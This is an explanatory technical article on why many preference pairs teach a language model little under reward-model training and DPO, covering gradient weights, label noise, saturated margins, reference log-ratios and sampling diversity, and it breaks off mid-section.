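# Uninformative preference pairs in reward modelling and AI feedback: causes and remedies

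## How a preference pair teaches a model

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers use comparisons between responses to steer what the model writes. By then, the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus (pretraining) and to imitate good responses to instructions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Imitation takes a lot of work because somebody has to write the good responses, and for an open-ended prompt many different responses would be acceptable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train on them.

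A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). Preference datasets commonly hold tens of thousands of pairs, but a model learns very little from many of them. A pair is uninformative when training on it changes the model only slightly, or in no consistent direction. The arithmetic of a single training step explains why this happens.

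### From a prompt to a labelled pair

The example used throughout is a pair that Liu and colleagues use in their survey. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many language models. A user asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. Google's Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before. OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political offices change hands and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, so it is the chosen response and Flan-T5-XXL's is the rejected one.

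Here the label came from a person. It can also come from a judge, a language model prompted or trained to pick the better of two responses, and such labels are called AI feedback. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure. The judge receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the prompt and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2. It may write out reasons before choosing. Lee and colleagues then took the probabilities of the judge producing "1" or "2" next and rescaled them to sum to one. Because judges tend to favour a position, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results to get a soft label, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. In their summarization experiment, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the SFT baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human labels.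 Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a textbook with the same title as the survey), reports that most of the popular datasets for direct training on pairs now take their preferences from a strong model.

Developers can use labelled pairs in two ways. They can train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then use reinforcement learning to make the policy (the language model in training) more likely to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Or they can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, using the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023).

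### The two losses

Both routes rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so a score has no absolute meaning. The model also does not allow ties, so two equally good responses still enter the dataset as a winner and a loser. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this limitation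 first.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

On the South African pair, this loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same. It falls towards zero as the Ramaphosa answer's score rises above the Zuma answer's, and grows without limit in the opposite case.

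DPO reaches a similar formula by a detour. The reinforcement learning route looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, for straying from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the best policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. Solving for the reward then gives

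$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \rho(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, and nobody can compute it. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap. Let $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ be the same ratio for the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\rho_\theta$ in place of $\rho$, yields the DPO loss:

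$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)$$

Lambert works through the algebra line by line and shows that the code needs only four numbers per pair: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model.

The loss depends on how much the odds have changed since the start of training, a point Zhao (2026) makes in *From Approximation to Emergence* when proving that the formula is equivalent to "reference-corrected" odds. A two-word answer is far more likely than a 33-word one, so suppose the reference model gives the rejected Zuma answer a log-probability of −4 and the chosen Ramaphosa answer −40. If training moves them to −9 and −30, the rejected answer has lost 5 and the chosen one has gained 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap inside the loss is 1.5, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to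 0.20, even though the wrong answer is still much more likely than the chosen one.

### The update from one pair

Write $d$ for the gap inside either loss. The loss on one pair is then $-\log \sigma(d)$, and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $-(1-\sigma(d))$. By the chain rule the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is that number times the gradient of $d$, which is itself a difference of two gradients. Training steps against the gradient, so apart from the learning rate one pair moves the parameters by

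$$(1-\sigma(d)) \times g, \qquad g = \nabla r(x,y_w) - \nabla r(x,y_l)$$

For DPO, $g$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. In both cases, $g$ is the direction that raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

The factor $1-\sigma(d)$ is the gradient weight. It is one half when the two scores are equal, shrinks towards 0 as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's, and grows towards 1 when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is slightly inaccurate in describing the weight as largest for pairs with similar scores.

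So far the label has been correct. Suppose instead that it is correct only with probability $q$. A wrong label swaps the two responses, which flips the sign of both $d$ and $g$ and turns the step into $-\sigma(d)\,g$. The expected step is

$$q\,(1-\sigma(d))\,g - (1-q)\,\sigma(d)\,g = (q-\sigma(d))\,g$$

A model that does not yet separate the responses has $d = 0$ and $\sigma(d) = \tfrac12$, which leaves $\frac{2q-1}{2}\,g$. A perfect label gives half of $g$. A label that is right 60% of the time gives a tenth of $g$, a fifth as much as a perfect label, and a random label gives nothing. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives an expression of the same form for label smoothing, which deliberately makes labels less certain.

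Although the average step is small, each doubtful pair still moves the model by half of its $g$, sometimes in the wrong direction. Of a thousand such pairs, about 600 push the model the right way and 400 the wrong way, so the net effect is that of 200 correct pairs. A soft label of 0.6, of the kind that Lee and colleagues trained on, produces the small average step for every pair, as long as the judge is in fact right 60% of the time.

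Noisy labels sharply increase the amount of data needed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model labels that flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and prove an error bound for a noise-corrected form of DPO that grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the bound is five times larger than with noise-free labels, and bringing it back down takes 25 times as many pairs. Their proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes the trainer knows the flip rate in advance, so it is more useful for showing how data requirements grow with noise than for predicting how many pairs a real training run would need.

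Noise also changes the preference that ordinary training converges to. The expected step $(q-\sigma(d))\,g$ vanishes once $\sigma(d)$ reaches $q$, so with $q = 0.6$ the model settles at a 60% preference for Ramaphosa over Zuma, even though one of them is the wrong answer. More generally, *ROPO* (2024) proves that under DPO, a flip rate of $\eta$ changes a true preference probability $P$ to $P + (1-2P)\,\eta$. A flip rate of 0.4 therefore reduces a preference of 0.9 to 0.58.

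### Where the product fails

The expected update is a product, so it is small if any factor is small. If the model already scores the Ramaphosa answer far above the other, the gradient weight is near zero and training on the pair again barely changes the model.

The difference $g$ can also vanish, however badly the model ranks the pair. It is exactly zero when the two responses are identical, and most of it cancels when they are nearly identical. Under DPO, for example, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so an opening that both responses share contributes the same gradient to each side. For reward models, Xie and colleagues show that the size of the update is at most a constant times the gradient weight times the distance between the two responses' representations, the internal vectors from which the model computes its scores. When they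 tested this by grouping pairs with almost the same gradient weight, updates within each group still grew with distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark that sorts pairs by type, the responses in reasoning pairs had the closest representations, and those pairs produced the weakest updates.

A small difference between two responses can determine which one is correct. One of the paper's examples is a pair of short Go programs that should return the largest prime factor of a number $n$. They differ by one letter: the correct program tests whether each candidate divisor `j` is prime, while the other tests `n`. Since $n$ is never prime in this task, the second program always returns 1. The Bradley-Terry loss gives this pair the same weak update as a pair of equally good paraphrases. Weak updates from similar responses are therefore harmful when the small difference matters, but useful when there is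 no real preference to learn.

A label near chance also cancels the update. This can happen because the judge is weak or because the two responses are close in true reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a true reward gap of 0.4 produces a 60/40 split even when the judge is not at fault. Zhao warns that pairs which are too similar tend to get noisy labels, and that obviously bad rejected responses teach only coarse lessons about format or refusal. Making responses differ more therefore reduces both similarity and label noise, but past some point it shrinks the gradient weight toward zero.

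A pair can also fail when none of the factors is at fault. The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but it is also 31 words longer than its rival, more formal and more hedged. The label does not record which of these earned the preference, and $g$ points towards all of them at once. The effect is clearest when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because training is then, as Liu and colleagues put it, logistic regression on feature differences. Each weight moves in proportion to how much the two responses differ in that feature. If they differ most in length, the weight on length moves most, and the pair produces a large, consistent update, but much of what it teaches is to prefer longer answers. In Zhao's account, raters prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications, the reward model picks up length as a predictor, and the policy then produces needlessly long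 answers that score well. The reward model can learn to separate length from correctness only from other pairs, in which the shorter answer is the right one.

### Two meanings of "large margin"

Papers on preference data often use "margin" for two different quantities. The explicit margin is the difference between the scores that a judge, a human rater or a finished reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses. The implicit margin is how far the policy has moved towards the chosen response over the rejected one relative to the reference model, scaled by $\beta$. It is the $d$ of the DPO loss, and it was 1.5 in the invented example above.

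A large explicit margin counts in a pair's favour, because whoever scored the responses saw a clear difference in quality and the label is probably right. If the implicit margin is large, the policy already makes the distinction, so the gradient weight is small and the pair teaches it little. While a reward model is being trained, a large gap between its scores for two responses likewise means that it has little left to learn from the pair, but when the finished model labels new pairs for DPO, a large gap is a reason to use the pair.

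Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, start from this conflict. Earlier researchers had improved results by picking pairs with large explicit margins, and others by picking pairs with small implicit ones, yet the two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same pair. In theory the two margins coincide once the policy has reached its optimum, so the distance between them measures what remains to be learned. In practice the distance can also expose a bad label. In one of their pairs the reward model put a wrong answer ahead by 6.2, while the policy put the correct answer ahead by 5.5. The distance of 11.7 was nearly seven times the dataset's average, and on that reckoning a pair that teaches a mistake looked like one of the most instructive in the collection. (The policy's figure rests on the length-adjusted likelihood of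 each response. DPO's own implicit margin is zero for every pair before training, when policy and reference are still the same model, and so cannot rank anything.)

Liu and colleagues measure how much statistical information a pair provides. For a reward that is linear in its features, this is $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$ times the outer product of the feature difference with itself. It is high when the features contrast strongly and the outcome is uncertain. Unlike the gradient weight, $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$ falls off on both sides of $d = 0$, because it measures the expected value of a comparison before anyone has labelled it. When the model is confident, a new label is expected to add little. If the label contradicts the model's prediction, however, the update is nearly full size, and either the model or the label is wrong. Liu and colleagues also describe models that multiply the reward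 gap by a reliability figure for each annotator, so the same two responses are more informative when a careful annotator compares them.

How informative a pair is therefore depends on the model being trained as well as the pair, and also on the labeller, who determines the label. The South African pair can teach a lot to a model that scores both answers alike, but almost nothing to one that already scores the Ramaphosa answer much higher. Even the distance between two responses depends on the model that represents them. A measure of informativeness computed with one model may not hold for another, or for the same model later in training.

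## Pairs the model already tells apart

A pair's gradient weight, $1-\sigma(d)$, falls off quickly as the gap $d$ inside the loss widens.

| Gap $d$ | Predicted chance that the chosen response wins | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

A pair with a gap of 6 moves the model about 1/200 as far as a pair with a gap of 0 and the same direction $g$. At gaps of 2 or more, the loss and the weight are nearly equal, so the per-pair loss, which training code already computes, can be used in place of the weight.

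A reward model fresh from pretraining starts in the top row of the table. Its new output layer is untrained, so the two scores differ only by chance, and an obvious pair counts as much as a subtle one. A model already trained on preferences starts further down the table on many pairs. Suppose a team trains such a model on 1,000 new pairs, 900 with a starting gap of 6 and 100 with a gap of 0. The 900 obvious pairs have a combined weight of about 2.2 and the other 100 have a combined weight of 50, so the team pays for labels and computation on 900 pairs that supply about 4% of the signal.

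Most teams train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient size. Steps therefore do not shrink in proportion when all the pairs' weights shrink together, and a pair's influence depends on its weight relative to the others. In a dataset full of easy pairs, the few that the model still ranks incorrectly, including any with wrong labels, determine the direction of the steps.

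The gap itself never stops growing, but it grows ever more slowly. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solve the training equation for a single pair under DPO. For a pair that starts at zero, the gap after training time $t$ satisfies

$$e^{d} + d = \beta^2 t + 1$$

Reaching a gap of 2 takes 8.4 units of $\beta^2 t$. Going from 2 to 4 takes 49 more, and going from 4 to 6 takes another 351. In a real 2,000-step run, a curve of this form fitted the measured margin with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Part of the remaining variation arises because updates from hard pairs sometimes work against what the model learned from an easy pair, which shrinks the easy pair's gap and raises its weight again. An easy pair therefore has little effect most of the time, but its effect grows if the model begins to forget it.

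### Why every pair starts at zero in DPO

It is tempting to carry this reasoning over to DPO by asking how strongly the model favours the chosen response before training. But DPO's loss depends on a different quantity. Write $\Delta$ for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The gap inside the DPO loss is

$$d = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ belongs to the policy and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, the reference log-ratio, belongs to the reference model. In the usual set-up, which *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also follows, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair starts with a gap of 0 and a weight of one half.

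In the South African pair, the policy and the reference model both start with log-probabilities of −40 for the Ramaphosa answer and −4 for the Zuma answer (invented figures), so $d = 0$. Swapping the two figures would still give $d = 0$. DPO's first updates therefore give the same weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly as to pairs it ranks incorrectly.

The literature sometimes misses this. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that a pair gets almost no gradient if the reference model finds its chosen response very unlikely. Their calculation puts $\Delta_\theta$ near zero and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ far below it, which cannot hold at the start of a run in which the policy is a copy of the reference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, likewise describe the gradient as small whenever the reference log-ratio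 is strongly negative. In both cases the gradient shrinks only after the policy has moved. (Cha and Cho have a second argument that survives the correction: a distilled model that has lost a rare good behaviour will hardly ever produce it, so nobody gets to label it.)

Large starting gaps do occur in DPO when a team reuses old data. Suppose a pair ends one round of training with a gap of 4 and the team reuses it in a second. If the original SFT model remains the reference, the pair starts the second round with a weight of 0.018. If the newly tuned policy becomes the reference, the gap returns to 0 and the weight to 0.5, although the policy separates the two responses exactly as well as before. Resetting the reference therefore removes the saturation, and training makes full-sized updates for a distinction the model has already learned.

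With the same model and the same two responses, a pair that has full weight under DPO can have almost none under a loss without a reference model. The best known of these losses is SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses. If each word of the South African pair counts as one token, the 33-word Ramaphosa answer averages −1.21 and the two-word Zuma answer −2, a difference of 0.79 in favour of the right answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tried $\beta$ values of 2 and 10 for losses of this kind. The pair starts with a weight of 0.17 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.0004 at $\beta = 10$. These figures leave out SimPO's target margin, which would raise them.

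### How easy pairs drop out of a run

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up each pair's gradient weight from the equal start to the end of training, which gives the pair's total influence on the final model. In their main illustration, they trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons.

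After the first epoch, the pairs' totals were almost equal. By the end, a few pairs had large totals and the rest had stopped contributing. Over the same period, the average gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses grew from 11.7 to 128.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, that growth would correspond to an implicit margin of nearly 12 and a weight of about 0.00001.

Sasaki and Sato explain the pattern by approximating the model as linear in its parameters, which makes DPO a logistic regression on the pairs' update directions. If some setting of the parameters ranks every pair correctly, training converges towards the direction that maximizes the smallest gap, and only the pairs at that smallest gap determine this direction. For the 100-pair runs, they calculate that there are at most 14 such pairs in GPT-2 Small and at most 11 in GPT-2 Medium.

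A thousand passes over a hundred pairs is far from ordinary practice, and the linear approximation may fail in large models. Sasaki and Sato's runs on 1,000 pairs with larger models are more informative. If all pairs had equal weight, the most influential tenth would hold 10% of the total. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct they held 12% after one pass, 42% after two and 52% after three. In Mistral-7B-Instruct the figures were 11%, 40% and 44%. The weights were almost equal after the first pass, as the zero starting gap implies, but were concentrated in a minority of pairs by the end of the second. These percentages do not carry over directly to a single pass through 60,000 pairs, which contains as many updates as sixty passes through 1,000. An easy pair near the end of a large dataset may already have a wide gap when the model first trains on it, because it resembles earlier pairs.

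Continued training on saturated pairs can also harm the model. In the GPT-2 Medium run, the average log-probability of the *chosen* responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and the gap widened only because the rejected responses fell faster. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found the same pattern in Pythia-410M, another small model. The margin grew by 14.45 while the chosen responses lost 11.90 log units and unrelated responses lost 27.55. The probability moved to outputs that were already the most likely. When they weakened the push against rejected responses that had become very improbable, the margin grew by only 8.48, but the chosen responses gained 1.17. A growing margin is therefore poor evidence that the model is getting better at writing the chosen kind of answer.

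### When the reference model favours the rejected response

The South African pair in the invented figures is an extreme example of the opposite problem, in which the reference model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability than the chosen one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024 in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Well-known models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on most of the common preference datasets, even though preference training seems designed to raise ranking accuracy.

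They then trained three models on HH-RLHF with DPO. The loss fell steadily, mostly because the models widened the gap on pairs they already ranked correctly. When Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model had ranked incorrectly at the start.

Their theorem explains how the loss can fall without the order changing. Let $c = -\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so that a positive $c$ is the reference model's lead for the rejected response. The policy ranks the pair correctly when $\Delta_\theta \ge 0$, which is the same as $d \ge \beta c$. In terms of the loss, the ranking is correct if and only if

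$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, training starts at a loss of 0.693. The ranking flips when $d$ reaches 2, by which time the loss is 0.127 and the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. Most of the possible reduction in loss comes before the order changes. Under Xu and colleagues' equation for a single pair, a lead of 60 would take about 49 times as long to overcome as a lead of 20.

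A lead of 20 does not necessarily mean that the model has learned the wrong preference, because longer responses are usually less likely and chosen responses are usually longer. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies of 40–42% for four tuned models, which is below chance. With log-probabilities averaged per token, the same models scored 53–54%, so length explains part of the apparent failure.

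Another part comes from the objective itself. The ideal policy under both DPO and reinforcement learning has a log-ratio of $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ plus the true reward gap divided by $\beta$. If 80% of people prefer the chosen response, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$ that adds 13.9 to a starting log-ratio of −20, so even perfect training leaves the rejected response ahead by 6.1. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning pursue different objectives in such cases. That goes too far, since the formula gives both methods the same optimum whichever response the reference model favours. But they are right that a poor reference model can make the wrong order optimal. Chen and colleagues estimated how often this happens by computing the accuracy of an ideally trained policy. The median over a range of $\beta$ values was between 93% and 99%, depending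 on the model, so the objective accounts for little of the shortfall. (The estimate is generous, because it treats pairs on which all raters agreed as almost certain.)

Yuan and colleagues later tried to change how much these pairs count. They use the term "premature satisfaction" for cases where the weight falls because the policy has improved on its reference, even though it still ranks the pair incorrectly. They found that about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of some 61,000 pairs with GPT-4's ratings, have a negative reference log-ratio even when the reference model has already been tuned with SimPO. Their remedy, HyPO, replaces a negative reference log-ratio with zero. In the example with $c = 20$, the weight then starts at 0.88 and is still 0.5 when the policy begins to rank the pair correctly. With everything else held equal, HyPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to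 60.4%, and a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons. They also report much larger gains over DPO, but those runs add a stronger reference model and an extra margin. They warn that HyPO may amplify wrong labels, since the reference model's ranking is sometimes correct when it disagrees with the label.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) seems to recommend the reverse, reducing the weight of misranked pairs. It reports a rise in length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B. However, "misranked" here means that the implicit margin is negative, so the policy has moved away from the chosen response since training began. HyPO acts on pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly before training. A pair that keeps moving the wrong way while the rest of the data improves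 may be mislabelled, which could explain why reducing its weight helps. When Liu, Yu and colleagues increased the weight of such pairs instead, the results fell below DPO's, but they used a far stronger setting for that test (an exponent of 1 against 0.05), so it is weak evidence about which direction is better in general.

### Does the order matter for what the model writes?

Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Many responses in a preference dataset are ones the model would almost never produce, so whether it ranks two of them correctly may have no visible effect on its output. In their Pythia 2.8B runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy stayed close to the reference model. When the policy moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

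Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that a form of win rate is the only evaluation of a generative model that respects both what people prefer and how often each response occurs. DPO does not directly optimize this win rate.

In some studies, however, better ordering has come with better answers. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that a method designed to recover the order of several ranked responses improved the ordering and achieved the highest AlpacaEval win rates across the model families in its tests. HyPO also improved the two together. But a new loss changes many things at once, so neither result shows that the better ordering caused the better answers. The link can also be weak. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on UltraFeedback, SimPO ranked 54.6% of pairs correctly and DPO 47.0%, but their scores on IFEval,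 which tests instruction-following without a judge model, were 60.9% and 60.6%.

Ranking accuracy is therefore most useful as a diagnostic. A low value shows that the dataset's responses are far from what the model would write, or that their lengths differ a lot. A team should find out which before changing the loss.

### Keeping the pairs informative

The easiest step is to measure the score gap in each pair before training. With an existing reward model, this requires no labels. If the model scores two responses 4 points apart, it predicts which one will be preferred with 98% confidence, so a team can leave most such pairs unlabelled and check only a small sample for errors.

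For a fresh DPO run, a team can compute the reference log-ratios, both in total and per token, and record the implicit margins after a short trial run. For a continued run, the team should compute the margins from the policy and reference model that training will use. If margins stay unexpectedly small, the labels are worth checking, because label noise can shrink them. When Xu and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in one experiment, DPO's final margin dropped from 1,041 to 114. Using these measurements to select pairs, for example with a metric that combines explicit and implicit margins, is a separate question about filtering.

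If many gaps are already large, new responses help more than further passes over the old ones. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared UltraFeedback's original responses, which came from other models, with responses that the model in training had generated for the same prompts. The reference log-ratios of the new pairs varied less and averaged closer to zero. Using the new pairs therefore removes many of the large leads that make a ranking hard to flip, and directs training towards answers the model produces.

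When training moves to new responses, the reference model should usually be updated too. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes what happens when image-and-text models train on progressively harder pairs with a fixed reference: the margins in late stages become so large that the gradient vanishes. Updating the reference at each stage keeps the margins moderate, but it also does less to keep the trained model close to the original.

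A team can also move the reference only part of the way toward the current policy. Xu and colleagues derive a reference that is the product of the original model's probabilities, raised to the power $1-\alpha$, and the current policy's, raised to the power $\alpha$, rescaled to sum to 1. This multiplies every implicit margin by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a margin of 4 falls to 2, and the pair's weight rises from 0.018 to 0.119.

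Harder prompts help because they leave the model something to correct, but if they are too hard, the model rarely produces a good response to use as the chosen one. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with their own loss on three sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, where the base model already solved over 70% of the problems, both methods reached 100%. On AIME 2024, where it solved none, both ended at about 12%. The methods differed only on MATH, where the base model solved 37%, their loss reached 98.7%, and DPO reached 93.8%.

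The last remedy is to stop training earlier. Validation loss is one signal for when to stop, since Chen and colleagues found that DPO corrected substantial numbers of rankings only long after the model had begun to overfit. But validation loss is not enough, because in their runs the win rate started to fall while the test loss was still improving. Tracking the log-probability of the chosen responses and periodically judging fresh samples as well is safer. On a small dataset, even the second epoch is suspect. In Sasaki and Sato's Llama run, the most influential tenth of the pairs went from 12% of the total weight to 42% in that epoch.

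## Sampling responses that differ enough to compare

Fresh responses help only if the two in each pair differ, because near-copies produce weak updates and unreliable labels. The answers in the South African pair differed because they came from two very different models. If GPT-4 had answered twice, both answers would probably have named Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

### Why two samples come out alike

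A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The temperature setting $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two continuations have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.6 turns them into 0.91 and 0.09. The chance that two samples differ at that token falls from 32% to 16%. A team that samples at low temperature to get clean text therefore gets more pairs of nearly identical responses.

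Tuning concentrates a model's probability on fewer responses. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training on 15 tasks. They drew 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and calculated how many distinct responses the 16 amounted to, on a scale from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated). The pretrained model scored about 3.4 and the finished models about 1.8. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the figure was 1.3. The wording often became more varied as the content narrowed, so two samples can be worded differently and still make the same points.

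Part of the cause lies in preference data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour typical text, meaning text that a pretrained model finds likely. They took 6,874 pairs from the HelpSteer dataset in which both responses had the same correctness rating, and found that raters still gave higher helpfulness ratings to the more typical response. (Typical text may also be clearer, so some of this could be a real difference in quality.) Suppose the reward includes a bonus of $\kappa$ times the log-probability under the reference model. Among equally good responses, the best policy is then

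$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\kappa/\beta}$$

This has the same form as lowering the temperature. If $\kappa$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, and two equally good answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 end up at 0.94 and 0.06, so each round of preference training can make the next round's samples more alike.

Other stages besides preference training also narrow a model's output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the Tulu 3 models at 45.4% before tuning, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so the largest drop came before any training on preference pairs. In Olmo 3, how much diversity was lost at each stage depended on the SFT data. The reasoning models, whose SFT examples came from only two teacher models, lost 62% of their diversity at SFT and 4% at DPO. The ordinary chat models, which had more varied SFT data, lost 38% at SFT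 and 23% at DPO. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that the role markers around each chat turn also narrow the output at inference, and that a high temperature does not undo the effect.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's outputs can be either less or more varied than the data it should match, depending on the model and the dataset. A team should therefore measure how varied its own model's outputs are before choosing a remedy.

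Finally, some prompts have one obvious answer. *SimpleStrat*, a proposal for more varied sampling, opens with the example of a model that chose "rock" 99 times out of 100 at rock-paper-scissors. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the answers sampled after alignment meant the same thing.

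Easy prompts cause the same problem even when the responses are worded differently. On GSM8K, the finished Olmo 3 reasoning model was right 93% of the time and the pretrained model 56%. If every problem were equally hard, one of two sampled answers would be right and the other wrong 13% of the time for the finished model and 49% for the pretrained one. Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers both figures.

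### Measuring the sameness

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how similar a model's responses to the same prompt are. It sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, at a temperature of 1.0, and converted each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. It then compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 responses was above 0.8. Responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

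Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found nearly the same average similarity, 0.805, in 15 newer models. But they object to the comparison with unrelated prompts, because any two answers to one question share a topic and vocabulary. They looked instead at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% were above 0.8. In the original data, pairs of responses to the same prompt passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The sameness is real but smaller than it first appeared. Neither study measured how much people's answers would vary.

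Embedding similarity is a poor test for duplicates when building pairs, because a rule that discards every pair with similarity above 0.8 would throw away between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas. Counting ideas directly is more informative. Of the 617 responses in which Schaeffer and colleagues' models committed to one metaphor for time, 85% compared time to a river, so two responses drawn at random from that pool would both use the river metaphor 72% of the time.

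Two different ideas can also be equally good, and a label on such a pair is arbitrary. Preference training needs pairs that differ in quality, and drawing more samples makes them easier to find.

### What more samples buy

If a behaviour appears in 1% of a model's responses, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent samples shows it is $1 - 0.99^n$. If the rewards of the responses to a prompt are also normally distributed, the average gap between the best and worst of $n$ samples is a known number of standard deviations.

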